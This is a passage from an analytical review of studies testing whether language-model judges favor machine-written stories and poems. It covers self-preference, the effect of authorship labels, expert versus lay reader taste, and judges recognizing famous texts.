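Professionally written fiction has few such mistakes, and the relationship may be reversed there. Sui scored passages with a small model trained on expert readers' preferences, and the scores rose very slightly with perplexity, with an average correlation of 0.07 for human writing.

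The paper is also inconsistent about which model measured the perplexity. Tutone and colleagues state in their results that they used the same model as the judge, which would be Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but in their methods they name Llama-3-8B. Perplexity scores from Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model without post-training, would only approximate the judge's own.

Either model might also have seen some of the Reddit stories during training, which would make those stories look more predictable than unfamiliar ones of the same kind. Sui avoided the forum partly for this reason.

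### Translated stories and a single judge

Many readers probably read different versions of the stories than the judge did. About 91% were native Italian speakers, and the website offered every story in both English and Italian. The five models translated their own stories, and Gemini 3 Pro, one of the five, translated the human ones. Anyone reading in Italian therefore read machine translations of the human stories, which may have lacked the original mistakes. If the judge read the English versions, as seems likely, it may have seen flaws that many readers did not, which could explain part of its preference for machine stories.

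It is unclear how much translation by Gemini changes a story's style. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) tested a related task, having models rewrite personal narratives. Perplexity fell by 22.6% with GPT-5.4 but by only 4.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The website recorded which language each person read in, so comparing the Italian and English ratings would be a direct test, though the English group may be too small to give a clear answer.

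The length limit is less of a problem. The machine stories had at most 500 words if the models followed their instructions, while stories in the forum collection averaged about 734. Unless the randomly sampled forum stories were unusually short, the judge favored the shorter set, so a preference for longer stories can't explain its scores. The limit might still have helped the models, since a short story is easier to keep coherent.

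The human and machine writers also worked from different premises. The researchers drew both sets at random from the same forum, so neither side should have had systematically better material. Using the same premises would have reduced noise and let each human story be compared directly with a machine story on the same subject.

The greater limitation is that all the judge's scores came from one model, which is older than the five that wrote stories. Tutone and colleagues chose it because other researchers can run it and their own computing resources were limited. They acknowledge that other judges may be biased to different degrees.

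Some evidence suggests that the preference extends beyond Llama 3.3. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models and eight reward models, which are trained to output scores for use in training other models. Each model had to pick the preferred story from a set of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Some sets included a human story from WritingPrompts. GPT-4o did best, with 66.3% correct overall. These models generally did worse when the preferred story was human and the other three were by machines than when machines had written all four. Xia and colleagues infer that the models tend to favor machine stories.

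That inference is weaker than one based on a comparison with readers' ratings, because the human story was the right answer in every set that included one. The lower accuracy might mean that those sets were harder. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote some of the competing stories, so self-preference may have contributed to their mistakes.

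## Model judges and machine-written poems

Unlike fiction, some poetry can be judged partly by fixed rules. A classical Chinese poem in a fixed form must have a set number of lines and characters, rhyme in the right places and follow a pattern of tones. Anyone who knows the rules can check them, so experiments with such poems can reveal a model judge's clear mistakes as well as differences in taste.

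### Six models write and judge Tang poems

In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025) had six models write about 15,000 poems in the style of the Tang dynasty, a high point of Chinese verse. The models were Mistral 7B, Google's Gemma 2 and four from Chinese developers: Qwen2.5, GLM-4, Baichuan2 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. All six are small models from 2023 and 2024 that anyone can download.

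Each request combined one of four verse forms, one of five poets to imitate, one of five themes, one of five emotions and one of five images, which makes 2,500 combinations per model. One prompt asked for a sad poem about parting in the style of Du Fu, with willows in it, as a quatrain of seven-character lines.

All six models then scored the poems from 1 to 5 on five qualities: adherence to the rules of verse, relevance to the theme, consistency of emotion, imagery and structure, and authenticity of language. Each judge saw the poem and the details of the request, but not which model had written it. But the prompt gave the imitated poet's name under the label "Poet", so a judge could have mistaken an imitation of Du Fu for his own work and scored it generously.

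The judges gave higher scores to poems by Qwen, Gemma, GLM and DeepSeek than to those by Baichuan and Mistral. Ma and colleagues then gave two experts in classical Chinese poetry 50 anonymous poems by each of the three models that other models had ranked highest (Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma). The experts rated Qwen's poems much higher, at 4.53 on average, than Gemma's (3.76) or DeepSeek's (3.72), although the model judges had rated the three almost equally.

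### The broken rules that the judges missed

The main weakness of Gemma's poems was that they broke the rules. The experts gave them 1.72 for following the rules, compared with 4.46 for Qwen's. Gemma kept writing seven-character quatrains when the prompt had asked for another form, and it sometimes put English words into Chinese lines. One line about old dreams drifting like smoke on the wind ends with the English word "blown". The experts still liked much of what Gemma wrote, and gave it 4.56 for theme.

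The model judges did not mark poems down for these violations. They also agreed more closely about the rules of verse than about any other quality. Before turning to the experts' scores, Ma and colleagues took that agreement as a sign that the models had learned reliable criteria. Averaging several judges' scores is a common way to reduce error, but it can't remove an error that all the judges make.

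The instructions may be partly to blame. They described this quality in terms of rhyme, tones and rhythm, with no requirement to check that the poem was in the requested form. A judge could reasonably give good marks to a well-rhymed quatrain even if the prompt had asked for eight lines, but the English words are harder to excuse.

Ma and colleagues also compared the two sets of scores poem by poem. On Gemma's 50 poems, the judges' average scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the experts' for theme and −0.18 for the rules. The second figure is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks, because the experts' average for the rules was 1.72. Most of their scores must have been near the bottom of the scale, which left few differences for any judge to match. The gap between the experts' low average and the judges' high one is better evidence. On Qwen's poems, no quality showed a significant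 correlation, but the experts' scores for imagery averaged 4.96, near the top of the scale, so there was almost nothing to rank.

One of the two experts was a lead author of the paper and the other was a collaborator on the project, so neither was independent. This matters more for their opinions of imagery than for their judgments of whether the poems followed the rules, which another reader could check by counting the characters and finding the English words.

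Ma and colleagues call their result an "echo chamber", in which models trained on similar text reinforce one another's standards. Their first evidence is that different judges favored different writers, but this seems to count against the claim, because judges with a common standard should rank the writers alike. The shared failure over Gemma is more persuasive evidence of an echo chamber.

None of this measures a preference for machine-written text, because machines wrote all the poems. Three of the four judges whose averages appear in the paper gave at least 4.50 across all six writers, while the experts' scores for the three best writers average 4.00. The judges might have scored poems by people, such as Du Fu, just as generously.

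### Did any judge favor its own poems?

Ma and colleagues compared the score each model gave its own poems with the scores other judges gave those poems. Baichuan, GLM and Mistral rated their own poems higher than the other judges did, while DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen rated theirs lower. But the first three were lenient with all writers and the last three were strict, so differences in leniency alone could produce this pattern.

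An appendix to the paper allows a different comparison for four of the judges:

| Judge | Average score for its own poems | Average score it gave | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 4.72 | 4.64 | 0.08 |
| GLM | 4.73 | 4.60 | 0.13 |
| Baichuan | 4.63 | 4.50 | 0.13 |
| Qwen | 4.06 | 3.86 | 0.20 |

Comparing scores from the same judge controls for its leniency, but not for differences in the quality of the texts. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for quality by comparing a judge's scores for its own text with a trusted outside assessment. Qwen has the largest difference in the table, yet the experts gave a sample of its poems 4.53, well above the 4.06 Qwen gave its own poems.

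The judges as a group gave Mistral's and Baichuan's poems the lowest scores, so a judge with no self-preference should have scored those poems below the average it gave across all writers. Mistral and Baichuan each scored their own poems above that average, which looks like a small self-preference of perhaps a tenth of a point or somewhat more. The Baichuan figure is doubtful because the paper prints the difference as −0.13, although the two averages beside it give +0.13.

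### Claude 3 Opus ranks 90 human poems

Other models have judged human poetry much more successfully. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation* (2025), Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues used 90 poems that Carolyn Lamb and colleagues had collected in 2015. Thirty came from *Poetry*, a leading English-language magazine, and 30 from magazines that paid $5 to $10 a poem. The other 30 came from a beginners' web forum, where they had received no positive feedback. The study measured a poem's quality by where it had been published.

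The researchers made 100 random sets of 15 poems, with five from each source, and asked Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o to rank each set. Each poem appeared in about 17 sets on average, and the researchers averaged its positions across them. Claude's final quality ranking had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the order of the three sources, and GPT-4o's had 0.82.

Lamb's lay readers had done far worse. Their highest correlation was 0.38, for novelty. Their correlation for quality, the fairer comparison with Claude's 0.87, was −0.33, which means they tended to prefer the forum poems to those from *Poetry*.

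Claude did worse without the comparisons. When it rated poems one at a time as good, medium or bad, it was right about 60% of the time and its correlation fell to 0.57. GPT-4o reached 0.62 on the same task. Model judges often see one text at a time, as in the experiments with stories and Tang poems, so these lower figures may better reflect how they perform in such settings.

The prompts for sets of poems also asked for results listed by author and title, so the judges probably saw the poets' names and may have recognized some. This can't fully explain the 0.87, because Claude reached only 0.57 on quality when it received all 90 poems at once in the same format.

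### Why this skill does not rule out a preference

A judge can rank human poems perfectly and still favor machine poems. Suppose a judge scores every poem accurately, except that it adds two points to any poem written by a machine. It would rank human poems worth 3, 5 and 7 correctly, but it would give a machine poem worth 4 a score of 6, placing it above the human poem worth 5. The experiment could not have detected such a bias because humans wrote all 90 of its poems.

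The skill could even contribute to the preference. In each set of 15 poems, the top-ranked poem scored 15 points and the last scored 1. Claude gave the *Poetry* poems an average of 11.65, the small-magazine poems 9.06 and the forum poems 3.33. It mostly separated edited poems from unedited ones, and was less decisive among the edited poems. If it did this by noticing clumsy phrasing and mistakes, a tidy but empty machine poem might pass for published work. Sawicki and colleagues did not check this, but adding machine poems to the same sets would be a simple test.

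### Lay readers prefer the machine poems

The best-known human baseline for machine verse is *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, a 2024 paper by Porter and Machery. They compared poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky, with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. They used the first five poems the model produced for each poet, regardless of quality.

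In one experiment from the 2024 study, people read ten poems, five by humans and five by ChatGPT, and rated them on 14 qualities. The 230 people who were told nothing about who wrote the poems preferred the machine ones. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalyzed these ratings and reported average scores for overall quality of 5.30 for the machine poems and 4.18 for the human ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. These averages come from the same readers and poems as the 2024 result, so they do not independently confirm it.

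A model judge that put the machine poems 1.12 points ahead would therefore match Porter and Machery's participants, and by their standard would show no preference for machine text. Most of those participants read poems a few times a year or less, so the judge might still be badly wrong by the standard of people who know poetry.

Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked the machine poems because they were easier to understand, and sometimes mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis accepts this explanation in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), but objects to the claim that the two kinds of poem are indistinguishable. He finds almost no original thought, metaphor or phrase in the 50 imitations, and shows that they use few verse forms. One of them copies the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*.

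Davis proposes a rule that needs no literary judgment, which attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule correctly classifies about 88% of the machine poems and 88% of the human ones. This makes the collection a poor test of why a judge prefers machine verse, since a judge that only favored regular rhyme would appear to prefer machine-written poems.

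He also thinks the poets chosen were unusually hard to read, and that Longfellow, Kipling or Frost might have done better. The ten poems in the rating experiment included one by Chaucer, and four of the five Chaucer poems in the full collection are in Middle English. Only five of the ten poems were by humans, so one that many readers could barely follow would noticeably lower the average human rating.

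Another experiment deals with some of these problems. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.5 the first part of each of 16 Czech poems, asked for one more stanza, and compared it with the poet's own. Both stanzas in each pair continued the same poem, so the machine did not get an easier subject. The 126 readers, mostly students and people the researchers knew, liked the machine stanzas more, rating them 2.0 on a five-point scale, against 1.4 for the poets' stanzas.

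The results also fit the idea that readers reward clarity. Readers thought the machine's contemporary stanzas made much more sense than the human ones (2.49 against 1.61). The scores for nonsense verse, where neither writer was trying to be clear, were close (1.80 and 1.71). But Davis's problem with rhyme also affects Marklová and colleagues' study, because GPT-4.5 often rhymed where the contemporary poets had written free verse.

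In Lamb's study, where every poem was written by a human, lay readers preferred beginners' poems to those from *Poetry* magazine. A lay taste for accessible verse may therefore explain how people rated the machine-written poems, even if machine writing has no special appeal. Claude 3 Opus ranked Lamb's 90 poems much as editors would, and nearly opposite to the lay readers. It is unknown whether its judgments of ChatGPT's imitations would be closer to those of editors or lay readers.

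### The missing test of self-preference

An experiment with Japanese haiku adds only a little evidence. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 rate five haiku in a pilot. Its scores ranged from 2 to 5, and the researchers did not compare them with human ratings. They also asked xAI's model Grok, which had written none of the haiku, to decide whether a person or a machine had written each one.

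Grok labeled all 12 human haiku as human, but it also gave that label to all 36 haiku by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and StableLM-7B. It did better with three other models, getting between 71% and 83% right when their haiku were mixed with the human ones. Grok didn't score the haiku for quality, so there is no sign that it favored GPT-5's. If it did favor them, it would probably be responding to the writing, without having recognized that a machine wrote it.

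Of these experiments, only the one with Tang poems had several models score both their own poems and one another's, and its hint of self-preference rests on small differences for two models that were weak writers. A proper test would have several current models write poems and score them blind alongside human poems, then compare their scores with ratings by lay and expert readers. Porter and Machery's poems and ratings are public, so researchers could already test for machine-text preference by giving the same ten poems to model judges.

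## Whether human readers also find the machine text better

If model judges choose machine writing because it is better, literary training should not make readers prefer human writing instead. Experts and lay readers disagreed about the five-sentence stories, but the only experts were two psychology students and the human writers were amateurs. A larger experiment used skilled writers and showed the same pairs of texts to experts and lay readers.

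### Writers and models imitate 50 authors

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and George Saunders. For each author, a writer received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a published passage by that author. The writer then wrote a new version of the passage in up to 450 words, with no time limit, and was paid $75.

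Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human excerpts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote 50 excerpts from the same instructions. The researchers paired every human excerpt with a machine excerpt based on the same summary, so neither had the advantage of a better plot.

The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The lay readers were 516 college graduates recruited online. Three experts and 19 lay readers compared each pair without knowing who had written either text. To judge quality, they chose the better-written excerpt, considering its coherence, fluency and effectiveness. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation.

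The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a narrower set of texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors from the list, cut them into passages and had GPT-4o summarize each passage. For each author, they trained a separate copy of the model to turn the summaries back into the passages. They kept the passages that the writers had imitated out of the training data. Each of the 30 models wrote one excerpt, which readers compared with the three human excerpts for that author.

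### The experts change sides

The table gives the odds ratios, with the approximate share of choices that went to the machine excerpt in parentheses:

| Machine writer | Experts, quality | Experts, style | Lay readers, quality | Lay readers, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 0.13 (27%) | 0.16 (29%) | 1.82 (57%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 1.87 (58%) | 8.16 (74%) | 5.42 (70%) | 16.65 (80%) |

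These odds ratios are easy to misread. Each one divides the odds that a reader chose the machine excerpt by the odds that the reader chose the human one. If readers choose the machine excerpt with probability *p*, then

odds ratio = [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p)/p] = [p/(1 − p)]²

The odds ratio here is the square of the odds that experts chose the machine excerpt, so a ratio of 0.13 means they chose it about 27% of the time, not 12%. The same formula reproduces the probabilities that Chakrabarty and colleagues give for the fine-tuned models.

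The results for the prompted models contradict the explanation that judges prefer machine text because it is better. Lay readers usually chose the machine excerpts, as a judge with that preference would, but readers with literary training usually chose the human ones.

Lay readers agreed about which excerpts were better only slightly more than they would have by chance (kappa = 0.08), while the experts agreed more (0.41). The lay readers' 57% is therefore a slight average preference among people who mostly disagreed about individual pairs. A judge can match that average but can't reliably predict what the next lay reader will choose. The experts' preferences give it a more consistent standard to match.

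After the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the machine excerpts. Lay readers preferred them by a wider margin, but the experts changed more, with their preference for the machine text on quality rising from 27% to 58%. Their earlier choices therefore can't have come from a general loyalty to human writers. An expert standard also can't justify always preferring the human text, since a judge with these experts' taste would have changed its verdict too.

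The change seems partly due to the loss of recognizable machine style. Pangram, a program that detects machine writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, experts were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more machine-like, while lay readers were much less sensitive to this. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's scores and the experts' choices. Together, the three stylistic measures tested accounted for about a quarter of it, so most of what the experts disliked remains unidentified.

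GPT-4o corrected the fine-tuned models' grammar and awkward phrasing, and the researchers generated a new excerpt when one left out part of the summary. The result also rests on only 30 machine excerpts, each used in three comparisons. Still, with expert and lay choices combined, readers preferred the machine excerpt on quality more than half the time for 28 of the 30 authors.

### The same excerpts, decided by majority vote

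Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report figures that look more dramatic. Experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs with prompted models, but the machine excerpt in 62.2% of pairs with fine-tuned ones. This January 2026 paper is not an independent replication, because it uses the same 28 writers, 50 authors and numbers of pairs. Its group of lay readers is smaller, at 131.

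The expert percentages are higher mainly because the paper counts each pair once, by the majority vote of three experts, while the 2025 analysis counts every reader's choice. If each expert has a 73.5% chance of choosing the human excerpt and the three choose independently, at least two will choose it about 83% of the time. The same calculation raises the fine-tuned models' 58% to 62%. This is only a rough check because experts' choices are not independent, but the two sets of figures are compatible.

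Combining votes also affected the comparison between experts and lay readers. In the January paper, the two groups' preferences did not differ significantly after fine-tuning: experts chose the machine text in 62.2% of quality decisions and lay readers in 68.9%. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who had 516 lay readers and counted every choice, found that lay readers favored the fine-tuned machine text significantly more than experts did.

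The January paper mainly adds an analysis of the reasons readers gave for their preferences. Lay readers often praised writing that "flows well" or was "easier to follow". One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences. Experts wrote more and pointed to particular lines, discussing the narrator's perspective, the imagery and whether the text explained too much.

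Experts could also be drawn to easy reading. In an interview after the experiment, one writer who learned that some preferred excerpts were machine-written admitted to "looking primarily for just readability". Short excerpts may encourage this. The experts' preference for the fine-tuned excerpts is also evidence only about how the models write a passage, because short excerpts cannot test whether a writer can sustain a plot or develop a character over a whole story.

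### Readers with different priorities

The disagreement between experts and lay readers raises the question of what it would mean for a judge to be right about quality. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, treat such disagreements as differences in what readers value. They start from a simple model in which reader *j* gives story *x* an overall value:

Uⱼ(x) = wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + wⱼdx_d

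Here *x₁* to *x_d* are measurable features of the story, such as sentence length or variety of topics, and the *w*'s are the weights this reader gives them.

Two readers can notice the same things in two stories and disagree about which is better, without either making a mistake, because they weight the stories' features differently. In an invented example, story A scores 0.9 for ease of reading and 0.3 for thematic variety, while story B scores 0.4 and 0.8. A reader who gives ease a weight of 0.8 and variety a weight of 0.2 values A at 0.78 and B at 0.48. A reader with the opposite weights values A at 0.42 and B at 0.72.

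To estimate real readers' priorities, Marco and colleagues combined five collections of human and machine stories, with 1,471 texts and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each text, including vocabulary, sentence structure, changes in emotional tone and predictability under a small Llama model. For each reader, they took pairs of stories the reader had rated differently, subtracted one story's features from the other's and trained a program to predict from the differences which story the reader preferred. They estimated the weight the reader gave each feature from how much it contributed to the predictions. Unlike the formula, the programs could also use combinations of features.

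The researchers then sorted the readers into two groups by these weights alone. One group, mostly lay readers, gave the most weight to readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to thematic variety, sentence rhythm and emotional tone. Literature students were divided between the two groups. Predictability mattered about equally to both.

These differences may partly reflect which stories people read, and not only their training, because critics read one set and lay readers another. For example, a program trained on comparisons between *New Yorker* fiction and GPT-4's will rely on whatever features separate the two, and a lay reader's judgments of the same stories might have produced similar weights. The imitation experiment avoids this problem because experts and lay readers saw the same pairs.

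If readers have different priorities, "real quality" is an incomplete standard for a judge. A text can be better for every reader if it is at least as good on everything that any of them values and better on something, such as the same story with its spelling mistakes corrected. But when one text is clearer and the other has more varied themes, anyone who claims the judge chose the better one needs to specify whose priorities count. Some verdicts are still worse than others, because a judge can misread a text, contradict itself or apply priorities that no group of readers shares.

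### Stronger and weaker human opponents

The human writers matter as much as the readers. Marco and colleagues report how often readers favored the machine texts in four of their collections:

| Human writers | Machine writers | Readers | Machine text favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writers | BART-large | Business students | 57.59% |
| Writing students | 12 language models | Literature students | 22.95% |
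| The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | Critics | 13.12% |
| *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | Critics and writers | 2.16% |

BART-large, a small model that predates ChatGPT, was the weakest machine writer but had the best result. It was compared with ordinary people writing film synopses, while GPT-4 was compared with professional authors. Any claim that a judge overrates machine writing, or that machines now write better than people, depends on which people wrote the human texts.

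The readers' expertise also rises down the table, so the table can't show how much of the fall comes from better human writers. In the imitation experiment, switching from expert to lay readers alone changed the machine's share of quality choices for the prompted excerpts by about 30 percentage points.

A newer model did well with general readers even against famous authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 people compared human and machine passages, and 54% preferred the machine's. According to the online essay *Problems with AI prose*, Claude Opus 4.5 had been given each human passage and had written its own version. Readers split evenly between a passage from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian* and the machine's version. People chose whether to take the quiz, and the model had a published passage to work from, so the result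 is weak evidence about whether the model could invent an equally good scene.

A model judge can also prefer human fiction by a wide margin. In *SAGE* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), GPT-5-mini scored 100 short stories from 1 to 5 on their treatment of culture, emotion and philosophical questions. Fifty were canonical stories by authors such as Chekhov, Joyce and Borges, 30 came from commercial pulp magazines, and 20 were by versions of Mistral, Gemma and Llama. The canonical stories averaged 4.02, the pulp stories 3.85 and the machine stories 2.83.

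The machine stories scored significantly below the pulp fiction in all three areas. The gap was smallest for emotion, where they scored 3.36 against 4.04. The small difference between canonical and pulp fiction was not statistically significant in any area.

Wang and Zhou's results seem to contradict the experiments in which judges favored machine stories, but several conditions differed. The human stories were professional work, and half of the machine stories were average or poor ones from a collection that people had already rated. The instructions also covered cultural power and human existence, which may have penalized smooth but empty prose. The results don't show which difference mattered most.

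Wang and Zhou report more than 94% agreement between two model evaluators, not between a model and human critics. They also compared the judge's order within 15 pairs of stories with the works' established critical reputations, and the two matched in 13 pairs. Because the stories are so famous, though, agreement with their reputations could itself be a problem.

### Judges that recognize the text

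Wang and Zhou repeated the evaluation using only each work's title and author. The average score for each category changed by at most 0.09 points. They take this as a sign that the evaluation is robust, and argue that reputation can't explain the result because the machine stories had none.

The result could equally mean that reading the stories had little effect on the average scores. A judge that scored familiar works high and unfamiliar ones low could produce the same pattern in both conditions if it recognized many of the human stories from their text. It could easily recognize "The Dead", for example, without Joyce's name attached.

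*What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) provides evidence that judges do recognize famous writing. It tested DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on 30 texts ranging from the openings of novels by Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf to news reports and anonymous forum posts. In its reasoning, the model identified the source of four of the five literary passages, two of the five pieces of celebrated journalism, and none of the other 20 texts.

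The four recognized literary passages averaged 9.5 out of 10, while the unrecognized fifth, by James Baldwin, got an 8. One unrecognized passage is too little evidence to establish a bias, so Moëll wrote five new passages in the styles of the same authors. These averaged 1.2 points lower than the originals in the first run and 1.5 points lower over five more runs. Moëll acknowledges that the imitations were worse than the originals, which probably explains some of the gap.

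Moëll also damaged famous passages in controlled ways. Replacing their vocabulary with plainer words lowered the score by an average of only 0.41 points, while breaking up their sentence structure lowered it by 2.78. Simplifying everything at once, which turned Morrison's line "124 was spiteful" into "The house was bad", lowered it by 5.64.

These losses show that a passage's origin does not guarantee a high score, but they don't rule out that recognizing a passage affects its score. A passage is still easy to recognize after a few words are simplified, while heavy rewriting makes it worse as well as harder to recognize. Moëll had no human ratings of the damaged versions, so we can't tell whether the model deducted too many points or too few.

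A test that compares famous human writing with new machine writing can hide a model judge's preference for machine text. The judge might favor machine style in general but give Woolf a 10 because it recognizes the novel. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left the authors' original passages out of the quality comparisons for a similar reason, since human readers might have known them or found them online. A fairer test of a model judge would use skilled writing that it has never seen, such as the 150 excerpts by the creative writing students, and compare its choices with those of both groups of readers.

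### Whose taste the judges share

Groups of readers disagree about whether machine text is better, so its quality can explain a judge's preference for it only by the standards of a particular group. Model judges do not consistently agree with any one group. On the five-sentence stories, model judges and lay readers preferred the machine text while experts did not, and the judges' preference was stronger than the lay readers'.

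How well a model judge's scores predict human preferences can depend on the quality scored and the group of readers. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a model judge scored texts for novelty and for pragmaticality, which is roughly whether the expressions work in their context. Higher novelty scores predicted the preferences of both experts and online volunteers, but higher pragmaticality scores predicted only the volunteers' preferences. The volunteers compared pairs in which models had written both texts, so their choices don't show whether they prefer machine writing to human writing.

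Claude 3 Opus's ranking of human poems matched expert taste most closely. GPT-5-mini's low scores for machine fiction also agree with the critics who preferred *New Yorker* stories. That match is less convincing, because the model barely distinguished canonical stories from pulp and may have recognized many of them.

Some of the language-model judges' verdicts match neither group of readers. The judge that Tutone and colleagues tested favored machine stories more than their volunteers did. A preference for accessible verse also does not explain why the judges of Tang-style poems overlooked stray English words.

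Model judges also do poorly on a broader test of writing preferences. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 language models chose the text that people preferred in an average of 53.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o3 was right on 72.0% of the poetry pairs but 21.7% of the scriptwriting pairs, so on scripts it usually chose the text that people had rejected. Reward models did slightly better on average, at 58.2%. Training them on expert edits is one way to aim for a particular group's taste.

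## What changes when the judge is told who wrote the text

Most of the experiments so far hid the author from the judge. When researchers name an author instead, model judges usually mark down text labelled as machine-written, whoever wrote it. A judge that prefers machine prose can still have this bias, because it can respond to the label as well as to the writing.

### Thirty styles and three sets of labels

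For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) built their test from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells one trivial story in 99 styles. A man quarrels with another passenger on a bus, and two hours later a friend advises him about a button on his coat. The researchers took 30 retellings from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a Cockney version and one without the letter "e". GPT-4 wrote its own version of each from the plainest telling in the book and a short instruction naming the style. The paper first appeared in October 2025 as *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*.

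The judges saw both versions and chose the one that better matched the style. In the blind condition, the texts had no authors' names. In the true-label condition, one was marked "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". In the swapped condition, the labels were switched. The 556 people each compared five pairs under one condition, while 13 models, not including GPT-4, each compared all 30 pairs three times under every condition.

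The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's version:

| Judges | Blind | True labels | Swapped labels | Shift from true to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Human and model judges both shifted toward whichever text was labeled as human-written, and the models shifted two and a half times as far. All 13 models shifted more than people did on average. Compared with judging blind, the models chose the machine-written text 19.6 points less often with true labels and 14.7 points more often with swapped labels, for a total shift of 34.3 points.

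Queneau is a famous author, so the models might have been responding to his name. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on the models with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The shifts were about as large as before both times.

The labels affected verdicts even on a rule that anyone can check. GPT-4's attempt to avoid the letter "e" contains nine e's. The models chose it in 28.9% of trials when it was labeled correctly and 63.9% when it was labeled as Queneau's. GPT-4o Mini praised it for leaving the letter out. People chose it less often when it was labeled as Queneau's (18.2%) than when it was labeled correctly (38.7%), but with just over 30 people in each condition, the difference could be due to chance.

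### How a judge can like machine prose and mark it down

The science fiction pair shows the models' bias towards machine-written text and their bias towards text labelled as Queneau's. Queneau's version has a Martian, a flying saucer and invented words such as "vrxtz". GPT-4's version moves the bus to a space station and mostly renames things, so the overcoat becomes a "space jacket". In the blind condition, the models chose GPT-4's version in 79% of trials and people chose it in 50%, a machine-text preference of 29 points. With true labels, the models chose it in only 46% of trials. When it was labelled as Queneau's, they chose it in 85%.

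The labels could have shifted the models' choices without changing which prose they prefer. Suppose a label moves a judge's choices by 17 points in either direction, half the models' average shift. A judge that picks the machine text 60% of the time when blind would pick it 43% of the time with true labels and 77% with swapped ones. A researcher who ran only the true-label condition would conclude that this judge prefers human writing.

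Averaging the true-label and swapped conditions roughly cancels the labels' effect, because each text has each label once. For the science fiction pair, the models' average is 65%, so they still favored GPT-4's version. Across all 30 pairs, the averages are 47% for models and 55% for people, close to their blind choices. Both groups still seem to have responded to the prose as well as the labels.

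One pair out of 30 can't establish a general preference, and the result for this pair rests on about 40 choices by models and 30 by people in each condition. Across all 30 pairs, models that weren't told who wrote the texts chose GPT-4's versions slightly less often than people did. The experiment therefore shows no preference for machine-written text, unlike the short-story experiments. But its judges were asked which text matched a style, not which was better written, and its human author was much more skilled than the amateurs in those experiments.

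Even in the blind condition, the models' instructions named Queneau as the author of the original story. A model that knew the book could therefore have recognized his retellings, as DeepSeek R1 recognized other famous prose.

The models also had to explain their choices, and the explanations changed with the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented words when the text was labeled as his and called the same words excessive when it was labeled as GPT-4's. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so we can't tell from them what caused the choice. But since the explanations changed while the text stayed the same, a detailed, plausible critique is poor evidence that a judge was responding to the prose.

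### Fourteen models as judges and writers

Haverals and Martin ran a second study that tested whether the labels were unusually persuasive because of some peculiarity in GPT-4's writing. GPT-4 and the 13 judges each wrote all 30 styles, then all 14 models judged every version against Queneau's, making 17,596 choices. They chose the machine version in 54.5% of blind trials, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with swapped labels, a shift of 25.8 points between the two labelled conditions.

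The shift ranged from 70 points toward the human label to 6.7 points toward the machine label, depending on the pair of judge and writer. But removing any one model, as judge or as writer, left the average shift between 23.6 and 27.1 points. In almost a third of cases, swapping the labels made the same judge choose the other text.

The blind trials could be used to test for self-preference, because every model judged its own writing and everyone else's. Haverals and Martin report how much the labels changed each judge's choices for each writer, but not how often each judge chose its own versions when blind, so their results don't show whether any model favored its own work. They have published the individual choices, so other researchers could calculate the own-model excess. The 54.5% isn't evidence of a preference for machine text either, because no people judged the new texts.

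### Fairy tales in the style of Roald Dahl

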